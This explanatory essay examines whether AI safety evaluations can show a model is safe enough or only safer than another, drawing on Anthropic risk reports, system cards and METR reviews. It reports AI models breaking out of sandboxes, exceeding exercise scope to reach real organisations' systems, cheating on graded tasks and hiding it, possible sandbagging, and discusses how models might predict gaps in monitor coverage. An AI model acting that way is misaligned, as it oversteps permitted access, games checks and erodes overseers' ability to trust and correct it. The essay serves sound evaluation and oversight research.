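# Can AI safety evaluations show that a system is safe enough, or only that it is safer than another?

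## What a safety evaluation measures and what kinds of claim follow from it

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause harm, and how much. Developers run most of these tests themselves before they release a model. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent groups such as METR run others. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, and that questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence. The results usually appear in a system card, a long document that also gives the developer's own judgement of the risk. The developer may judge that the model is safe enough, or that it is safer (or at least no worse) than another model. Quite often the developer makes both judgements, and a reader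 can easily fail to tell them apart.

One example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 alongside Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions in high-stakes situations) as low. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. For one test, the testers deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives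 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Kovacs (2026) also mentioned the improvement in the headline of *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

"Low" describes a level of risk, whereas the percentages only rank the models and don't settle whether 3.1% is low enough. The rating can stay the same even when the percentages differ widely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which centred on Mythos 5 and one other model, also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Mythos 5 reached outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, about thirteen times as often as the model with the 3.1% figure.

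That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the rating is about catastrophe, and a model that picks up a stray password in a test has not caused one. Anthropic also doesn't base the rating on any single test. The August report supports it with a chain of claims: that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other protections would probably stop much of the harm that could still occur. Engineers call this kind of structured argument a safety case. Test results support some of the claims and have little bearing on others. But a reader who sees "low" beside "3.1%, down from 39%" could understandably think the rating was based on that number.

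### What the tests measure

Evaluators ask at least four different things about a model, and a good answer to one can sit beside a bad answer to another.

Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model can do if somebody wants it to. In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, models look for 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others have already found and published. Pogorelec reports scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Evaluators switch safeguards off in such tests because they want to measure the most the model can do. Drawing that out through prompting, tools or further training is called elicitation. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the evaluators failed to elicit it. Companies tie these results to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability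 that call for stronger protections. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 places that model above the CB-1 threshold, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It places the model below CB-2, at which it would in effect replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

Tests of behaviour, or propensity, measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The sandbox test is one example. The usual result is a harm rate, the share of trials in which the model does the harmful thing under a fixed scoring rule, and this rate depends heavily on the situation the testers set up. A test of skill can also produce a propensity result. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to measure its skill, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment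 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Evaluators also test safeguards separately. Fable 5.2 has classifiers, separate filters that block requests for things like exploit code, and evaluators try to get past them. A method that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed under a given attack and scoring rule. Filters can also wrongly block harmless work. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old. These are separate findings, because a filter may block fewer requests either because it has become more precise or because it has become weaker. Evaluators need to measure attacks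 as well as blocks to tell which has happened.

The last kind of evaluation, the uplift study, measures how much further people get with a model's help than without it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work on scenarios, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and asked graders how long the same work would have taken without the model. In the passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, the estimate was 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours on their own. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders' and participants' judgments about working without the model are opinions, and a control group would measure the difference more directly. Mowshowitz also complains that nobody has made clear what higher number would have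 crossed the threshold.

### Absolute, comparative and marginal claims

An absolute claim is that a system's risk is below a stated level for a stated use and set of threats. A complete claim has to include five things.

A claim that a system is safe enough must first specify the system. Naming the model is often too vague, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share a model but differ in what they will help with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards of the commercial product, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The product with its filters may behave quite differently. The claim must also specify the use, because a chat window and an agent with access to a company's servers offer different chances to do damage, and the threat, because a model can be low-risk for bioweapons and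 high-risk for fraud. Finally, it must give a tolerated rate, such as one harmful answer in 100,000 requests, and a degree of confidence that the true rate is below that.

"Low" does fairly well on the first three, at least for a reader who has gone through the documents behind it. But it has no rate, and its confidence is described only in adjectives, so it is hard to know what would refute it. By the start of September 2026, Anthropic had changed its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, a reason it had already discussed in the August report. The change may well have been right, but an outsider could not have worked out in advance how many incidents, or how serious, it would take.

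A comparative claim is that a system is safer, or no less safe, than a named alternative. It needs fewer parts: the comparator, a test that both systems took under the same conditions, and the size of the difference, with some allowance for chance. The sandbox result has most of these. It also shows how much the claim depends on the comparator. The new model is a great improvement over Mythos 5 but differs from Opus 5.5 by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be noise unless the number of scenarios was very large.

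The statement that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's names a comparator, but a complete claim would need to specify the set of attacks that both faced and the largest difference that still counts as equal. Anthropic also described the safeguards on Opus 5.5 as comparably robust to those on Fable 5.1. Such comparisons can link any number of models without establishing how safe any of them is, unless at least one has been measured against an absolute standard.

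A single sentence can make both an absolute and a comparative claim. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". If Opus 4.8's level was too high, the comparison could be correct even though Mythos 5's level was not low.

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline, so a marginal claim compares the world with the system to the world without it. If a rival's model already gives a usable poison recipe to anyone who asks, a new model that gives out the same recipe adds almost no danger, even if its own harm rate is very high. The size of the margin depends on the baseline. In the bacteriophage exercise, graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days longer without Mythos 5.2. Compared with a world that already has Opus 5.5, the new model saves 6.6 days, if the exercises were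 similar enough to subtract one figure from the other. A developer who always uses the latest rival model as the baseline could report a small margin at every release while the total risk kept growing.

### From "we saw no failure" to "it cannot fail"

Absolute claims differ in strength, and weaker ones are often mistaken for stronger ones. In a hypothetical test, a developer collects a large pool of requests for help with making a poison, draws 10,000 of them at random, and sends each one to its assistant. The developer then uses a fixed scoring rule to decide whether each reply would really help, and finds that none would. This result might lead to four claims.

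The claim that *no failure was seen* is a report of what happened, and it is true if the scoring rule works. A scorer that misses harmful replies in an unfamiliar language could also record no failures. Anthropic made a claim of this strength when it wrote that it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5. The wording is honest, but it does not estimate how often failures occur.

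The claim that *the failure is rarer than x in this test* covers the whole pool of requests, including those that the developer didn't draw. Ten thousand trials without a failure can support such a claim, but they don't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, that many trials would still produce no failures about 37% of the time. If it were 3 in 10,000, that would happen only about 5% of the time, so 3 in 10,000 is roughly the upper confidence bound, the highest rate still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the pool were really 100 requests, each in 100 slightly different wordings, the developer would learn much less from 10,000 trials.

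*It is rarer than x in use.* This claim requires test requests that resemble the real ones, which statistics alone can't guarantee. Suppose one real request in 1,000 comes at the end of a week-long conversation that gradually weakens the assistant's safeguards, and this succeeds in producing harm half the time. If the test pool had no such conversations, the harm rate in use is at least 5 in 10,000, above the bound, even though the developer made no error in the test or the arithmetic. The rate in the test can also be higher than the rate in use, because a deliberately weakened sandbox may well produce more trouble than an ordinary one.

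The model may detect when it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts, Anthropic's scoring linked the model's internal recognition of being tested to a choice it made. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour.

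Even a bound that carries over may not be reassuring. If the assistant receives a million such requests a year, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300 harmful replies.

No number of clean trials can show that a failure *cannot happen*. An assistant that fails once in a billion requests would pass the 10,000-trial test 99.999% of the time, and a longer test could still miss a rarer failure. Showing that a failure is impossible requires knowing how the system is built. For example, we know without testing that a program on a computer with no network connection cannot send an email. No one has a comparable argument that a model answering free-form questions from the public cannot give harmful replies.

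Researchers disagree about which safety claims an evaluation can support. Some think that evaluations, combined with other evidence, can support the claim that a system's risk is below a stated level. Others think evaluations can show at most that a system is safer, or no less safe, than a named alternative. A third group doubts even that, because published comparisons often rest on tests that differ between systems or measure the wrong thing. Another view is that a failure during an evaluation can reveal danger, but the absence of failures cannot establish safety.

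## The view that evaluations can support absolute claims

People who think evaluations can support absolute claims want AI developers to argue for safety the way engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants. Engineers combine test results, design features, operating limits and past experience into one argument, and a regulator decides whether the argument is good enough to grant a license. For an AI system, the argument would aim to show that it is "acceptably safe for this use", a much weaker claim than "it cannot fail". Holders of this view accept that no single test can certify a model, but they think several pieces of evidence together might support this weaker claim.

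Part of the appeal of layered safeguards is that together they can be far more reliable than any one of them. Suppose a filter misses one in 100 requests for help with a weapon, and staff who watch for suspicious accounts stop nine out of ten of those it missed. Only one request in 1,000 then gets past both. But this works only if the layers fail independently. If a user writes in a cipher that defeats the filter and that the staff can't read, the staff add no protection against that user. So anyone making this argument has to explain what each layer depends on as well as how well it performs.

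### How a safety case works

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for safety cases, made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for example that a model can't perform some harmful task. Evidence is material that people can inspect, such as test results. The argument, which is the easiest part to skip, is the reason for thinking that the evidence establishes the claim.

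For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot help an amateur break into a hospital's network, and offer as evidence that the model failed a set of hacking exercises. To get from the evidence to the claim, the developer needs subclaims that the exercises cover the steps a real break-in would take, that the testers got at least as much out of the model as an amateur could, and that nobody will later give the model tools that make the exercises easy. The last subclaim is an assumption about the future, and a good safety case states it openly so that somebody reopens the case if it stops being true.

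Lee and colleagues think that safety cases are harder to make for AI than for trains and reactors. Traditional engineers work from a specification and can expect the same input to produce the same behaviour. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. When a company builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice, and the safety case would then describe a system that no longer exists.

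Often there is also no known correct answer to check a system's output against. The paper's case study is an AI system for evaluating government tenders, and it is hard to say what score a bid objectively deserves. A ministry can, however, compare the system with the officials who previously did the job. In such situations, according to Lee and colleagues, risk arguments become marginal, meaning that developers infer safety from the system being no worse than a baseline, which in many cases nobody ever formally certified. The paper includes reusable patterns for both marginal arguments and absolute ones, which measure a system against a threshold of acceptable risk.

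Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report uses "marginal" and "absolute" in a different sense. It defines "marginal" risk as the risk Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers' systems, and "absolute" risk as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. Neither definition quite addresses whether one system's risk is below a stated level. The ratings at the end of each section of the report come much closer to answering that.

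### Anthropic's early safety cases

Anthropic has made the fullest public attempts at an absolute claim about a leading model, starting with a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the pilot as the first safety case from a leading AI company to address classic misalignment, where a model works against the people who run it. The 60-page analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Bowman also reported that current models could already do some "quite scary things" if unmonitored, and that the usual way of organising a safety case, around what a model can do, what it is inclined to do and how well people can control it, proved inadequate for them.

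The February 2026 report covered Anthropic's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff used. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that they would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. It rated the risk from automated research and development (R&D) as "very low" and the risk from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

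The sabotage rating rested on four claims about Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. The first was that experience and the model's training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. The second was that an alignment assessment (a broad set of tests for such goals and related behaviour) had found none that were coherent and dangerous. The third was that the model wasn't able to undermine that assessment. The fourth was that it had only limited ability to reason out of sight or to carry out long, complex tasks. Claims about what models can't do tend to stop being true as models improve. Six months later, Anthropic's main claim about ability was narrower, covering only what its models could do covertly.

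### The August argument

The August report focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic considers somewhat more capable. It opens with definitions that Mowshowitz quotes and mostly likes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's public account of how the model should behave). Honest mistakes don't count. The report defines risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations with safeguards in place.

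Anthropic then lists eight ways such harm might happen. For instance, a model might quietly put less effort into safety research, or hide a weakness in code for a later model to use. It might also poison its successors' training data, copy itself to outside computers, or interfere with decisions in a major government.

The next step is to split the harm into kinds. *Known* misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists, such as cheating on a difficult task. *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, widely enough that it ought to show up in training or testing. *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only under narrower conditions, which testers could plausibly miss. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

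chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The risk from naturally emerging misalignment along the listed routes is the sum of the three products. Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities, and he is right that they are true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure the factors. But they do show which factors must be small for the risk to be low. Anthropic has already observed known misalignment, so the chance that it exists is close to 100%, and the other two factors have to be small. For pervasive misalignment, low risk depends almost entirely on a small chance that it exists.

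Eight claims fill in the factors and deal with what the formula leaves out.

| Anthropic's claim, in brief | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Tests of whether they can reason and act without leaving visible signs |
| 2. Known misalignment does little expected harm | Observed misbehaviour, plus a judgement that it isn't catastrophic |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, training experiments, analysis of the training process, the alignment assessment |
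| 4. Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | Similar evidence, which bears on it less directly, plus judgement |
| 5. Safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Tests of monitoring, plus judgement about the response |
| 6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | Judgement |
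| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Judgement |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Judgement about how hard it would be and who would want to do it |

Tests matter most for the claims about covert capabilities, pervasive misalignment and monitoring. Anthropic can offer little assurance about harm that might come by a route not on the list, beyond its own effort to think of the routes.

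The claim about pervasive misalignment has the most elaborate support. Anthropic argues that such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with adversarial training, "somewhat unlikely" given the training process, and "unlikely" given the alignment assessment. It concludes that together these make it "very unlikely". This reasoning is legitimate if the four lines of evidence are independent. Suppose someone starts at even odds and each line alone would lower the probability of misalignment to 20%. Four independent lines would lower it to about 0.4%. But if all four depend on a shared assumption, such as that misalignment would be detectable, they could all be wrong for the same reason, and the probability might be much closer to 20%.

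One experiment in the August report shows how a model's behavior can complicate that assumption. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by whatever means worked. The result resembled a positive control, a model with a known fault that lets testers check whether their methods can find it. The model cheated more often when it had some idea of a grader, including in settings unlike its training, but otherwise looked fairly well aligned. It cheated significantly less when testers described an exercise as a test for cheating, and it often tried to hide what it had done when they warned it that they would check.

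The conclusion also depends on the definitions more than it may seem. If pervasive misalignment is by definition the kind that ought to show up in tests, then tests that find no sign of it are good evidence against it. The possibilities that are harder to rule out fall under context-dependent misalignment, where Anthropic has less evidence and says that it is less confident. Mowshowitz points out that the relevant context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. He thinks context-dependent misalignment might be the more dangerous kind and finds Anthropic's arguments about it weak, though he still thinks the claim is probably true.

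For safeguards, Anthropic argues that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that monitors could see many of those attempts and would catch at least one, and that staff would then act. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, they have about a 96% chance of catching at least one out of 30. But if the model needs only one attempt, the chance of catching it is 10%, and it may be lower if the model acts when monitors are less likely to notice.

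Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's tests of the monitors, in which the second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also threw out most of the real problems that the earlier stage had found. A METR staff member also attacked the system and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough understanding of its situation could in principle predict the gaps in the monitors' coverage.

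Mowshowitz rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from pervasive misalignment. If a model were misaligned across most of what it did and nobody had noticed, Anthropic's understanding of its own models would have to be badly flawed, and the safeguards rely on that same understanding. This is also a problem for the multiplication, because the share of harm that gets past the safeguards is probably higher than usual in the unlikely cases where such misalignment has occurred.

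### Why so much depends on covert capabilities

Most of the argument has the form "if something were badly wrong, we would have seen it". Its strength depends on how well a model can hide problems. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, then runs an assessment that would expose 95% of such models and never raises a false alarm. If the assessment finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. But if misaligned models hide well enough that the assessment would expose only 20% of them, the same result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

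So the claim about covert capabilities supports several of the others, even though it doesn't appear in the formula. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail. It also lists as a limitation of the argument that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

Anthropic's argument that its models are bad at hiding things may be circular. It relies on their poor results on tests of hiding things, but a model that was good at this might do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Testers can partly address this by telling a model to conceal something, giving it every help and encouragement, and measuring how well it does. They can also look at the trend across earlier, weaker models, since a sudden drop in performance on one kind of task would look strange. Neither check is conclusive, but together they give the claim some support. Mowshowitz,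 who is hard on much of the report, thinks the claim is probably true for now and will become less so.

Misbehaviour can go unnoticed if nobody looks for it, even when the model hides nothing. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The search missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

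In these incidents, the evaluation had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude hadn't outwitted its overseers. The incidents were in the logs, and Anthropic hadn't noticed them. Anthropic later ran a much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler filter flagged, and found nothing else as bad. That is better evidence than the original search. But when the February report came out with its "very low but not negligible" rating for sabotage, Anthropic didn't know about an incident from the month before.

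### What "very low" and "low" mean

In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases actively concealed what they were doing. In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low" out of caution, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

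Adding a margin for the chance that one's whole argument is wrong is good practice. But even without that margin, a rating of "very low" may not have been justified, because the overall risk includes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment. Anthropic rated that risk "low" on its own, and a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz makes this point and says he would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

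It is hard to tell whether he and Anthropic disagree, because nobody has defined terms such as "very unlikely". For pervasive misalignment, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" mitigation to mean that safeguards stop 60% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.4% of what pervasive misalignment would do if it existed and nothing stopped it. Another reader might take the same terms to mean 5% and 50%, which gives 2.5%, more than six times as much. Anthropic's February summary also uses such terms loosely. It rates some threats "very low" and one "low", then describes the risk from each of them as "low".

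In the February report, Anthropic wanted to prioritise forms of sabotage that would cause a very large increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and gave a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. This gives readers some idea of how bad such sabotage would be, but not of how likely Anthropic thinks it is.

A rating can also turn out to be wrong because of a fact that has little to do with the models. For eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report had named those filters among the protections behind its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic changed that rating from "very low" to "low". In a way, the correction counts in favour of safety cases, because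 Anthropic had written down which protections it was relying on, so when one of them turned out to have a large gap, it was clear which rating the gap affected.

### METR's outside reviews

METR has checked several of these arguments. In March 2026, it agreed that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). It drew on Anthropic's report and system card, outside research, confidential material, and its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. It thought some subclaims were weak. Its main disagreement, according to the summary published with the review (METR, 2026), was over how much the alignment assessment would have detected. METR accepted the conclusion partly because the public had by then used the model for weeks without a major incident.

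The review was more critical of the February report's section on automated R&D. This section covers the risk that AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries or leaves people unable to control the results. Anthropic's argument that this risk was "very low" relied on a survey of how its own staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion.

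METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like this. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument was about whether AI could fully automate research, so it didn't cover the possibility that AI might speed research up substantially, and dangerously, well before then.

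Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. But METR's own evaluations suggested the model couldn't do the necessary research, and nobody had publicly reported since the model's release that it had automated a key field. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR considered the changes Anthropic planned to make but still didn't think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

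These reviews are some evidence that evaluations can support absolute claims, since independent experts twice endorsed an absolute rating. But both times they relied partly on what had happened after the release, and a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence yet. A major incident could also have gone unnoticed in the weeks after release. When METR published its March review, nobody had yet found the January break-in by an early version of the same model. The break-in happened in an evaluation, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's reasoning, but it suggests how long such incidents can take to surface.

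Supporters of safety cases sensibly answer the timing problem by proposing that developers release models in stages. Anthropic, for example, first deployed Model 2 in a limited way, in places with better controls, before using it more widely inside the company. At each stage the developer makes an absolute claim about a narrow use, and experience of that use becomes evidence for the next claim. Staged release works better against failures that show up early and do limited damage than against a model that behaves well until it has more access.

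### What would make a rating checkable

Suppose Anthropic had written that its models had less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, by its own definition, within six months. Mowshowitz could then say whether his "medium" was 1% or 10%. The company could also say in advance what would change the rating. For example, it might raise the rating one level if monitors missed more than half of the sabotage attempts that testers planted, or if anyone found a serious incident that had gone unnoticed for three months. The January break-in would have met the second condition.

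Anthropic already does something like this for automated R&D. Its early-warning threshold is the point at which automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI began to speed up the work. In one of its tests, a model has to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Because Anthropic has given a specific figure, outsiders can dispute whether 85% is the right threshold.

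The threshold allowed a more precise disagreement than the word "low" could. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But they thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold, while Anthropic had judged that they hadn't. Even a numerical threshold can be hard to measure against, because estimating how fast research would have gone without AI is difficult even with full access to a company's records.

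Most people don't have access to the private data behind an evaluation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help competitors. A reader can see that METR agrees with Anthropic, but can't follow most of the reasoning. That is better than having only Anthropic's word, but the reader has to trust METR's judgement instead.

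Reviewers may also have too little information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who have only the document can check whether its argument is coherent, but they can do little to check whether the monitors work as described.

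The best defence of Anthropic is that expert judgement is unavoidable for now, because no one has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Anthropic also said in the August report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine it. A figure such as 0.3% would therefore be partly a guess, and might look more scientific than it was.

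That seems right, but it is a better argument for giving wide ranges than for leaving out numbers. An estimate of "somewhere between 0.1% and 3%" admits as much uncertainty as "low", and someone else can disagree with it. Developers can also measure parts of the argument without solving the whole, such as how many planted attempts the monitors catch, how long real incidents go unnoticed, and how often a filter included in the safety case is actually switched on. Anthropic's February ratings went wrong, or at least lost some of their support, over questions of roughly this kind, which did not require a theory of machine deception to answer.

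## The view that evaluations can support only comparative claims

Some people conclude that tests can't measure catastrophic risk precisely enough to show whether it is acceptable, but can still show that one system is more dangerous than another. The best available estimate of a risk might be "somewhere between 0.1% and 3%", for example, a thirtyfold range. Few researchers would say that evaluations can only ever support comparisons, but a milder version of the view is common. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence to calculate from. They consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute risk.

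### Why comparing is easier than measuring

A comparison can be correct even when both measurements are wrong. For example, an automatic scorer might catch only 60% of harmful replies. If model A gives harmful replies to 10% of requests and model B to 5%, the measured rates will be 6% and 3%. Both are too low, but they correctly show that A gives harmful replies twice as often as B.

The kind of scoring error determines which comparisons remain accurate. With this scorer, the ratio is right, but the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. A different scorer might catch every harmful reply but also flag some harmless ones, adding about two points to each model's score. It would report 12% and 7%, so the gap would be right but the ratio too small.

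Errors that affect one system more than the other don't cancel. Suppose an old model's true harm rate is 5% and a new model's is 8%, but the scorer catches 60% of the old model's harmful replies and only 30% of the new one's. The measured rates will be 3% and 2.4%, so the more dangerous model will look safer. The same can happen if one model recognises tests more often, or if testers put more effort into eliciting one model's abilities. Chance errors don't cancel either, which is one reason comparisons can need large samples. Cancellation is most plausible when comparing two versions of one model on the same test, and much less plausible when comparing a model with a person.

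Comparing systems also lets people put off arguing about how much risk is tolerable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established risk standards typically call for an explicit method for setting a tolerable level of risk, whereas AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, contrasts AI with nuclear engineering, where risk estimates often draw on records of how frequently components fail. Numerical estimates for AI, where they exist, often come from asking experts.

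Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An engineer can apply it without deciding how many deaths a railway may cause. But it gives a sensible answer only if the existing railway is safe enough, so it still depends on an absolute judgement that somebody made, perhaps a long time ago.

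Many decisions are choices between alternatives. A laboratory that is considering an AI system to spot hazards already has people doing that job, and they miss some. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, criticises a study that judged models unsafe for laboratory work because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. If a researcher catches 80% of hazards and a system catches 60%, and their errors are independent, together they miss 8%, while the researcher alone misses 20%. A system that fails the benchmark could therefore make the laboratory much safer.

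As with layered safeguards, the gain disappears if the researcher and the system miss the same hazards. A researcher who trusts the system too much may also stop looking carefully. Once the researcher's own detection rate falls below 50%, the pair does worse than the researcher used to do alone. Radpour acknowledges the danger of complacency and cites a medical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is the right sort of evidence because it compares the work with and without the system and doesn't assume that the errors are independent.

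### Choosing the baseline

The same result can look alarming or reassuring depending on the baseline. In a hypothetical trial, novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon, and 10% of those who use a new model succeed.

| Baseline | Success rate | New model's 10% relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with no AI of any kind | 4% | 2.5 times as high |
| Novices with ordinary web search | 5% | Twice as high |
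| Novices with the developer's previous model | 8% | 1.25 times as high |
| Novices with a rival's model | 12% | About 0.8 times as high |
| A trained technician without AI | 40% | A quarter as high |

The developer could truthfully write that the model more than doubles a novice's chance of success, or that it gives less help than a product already on the market.

A web-search baseline used to be nearly the same as a baseline without AI. Search engines now show AI-written summaries, so experimenters who want a control group without AI have to block the summaries. Anthropic compared Claude with the internet in its trials of bioweapons planning because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. That comparison is reasonable for measuring what someone gains by using Claude, but the measured gain could shrink as search engines improve, even if Claude remained just as useful to a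 weapon-maker.

The previous model is a good baseline for deciding whether to upgrade, and many evaluation errors are likely to cancel in the comparison. But the comparison gives no information about whether the previous model was safe.

*A rival's model* matters if a malicious user would switch to it. Williams and colleagues say that when an equally capable rival already has weaker safeguards, a company can weaken its own without adding misuse risk only if malicious users know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They doubt the first two conditions and think the last is unlikely to hold. The argument works even less well for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms additional people, even though it is no more harmful per user than the first.

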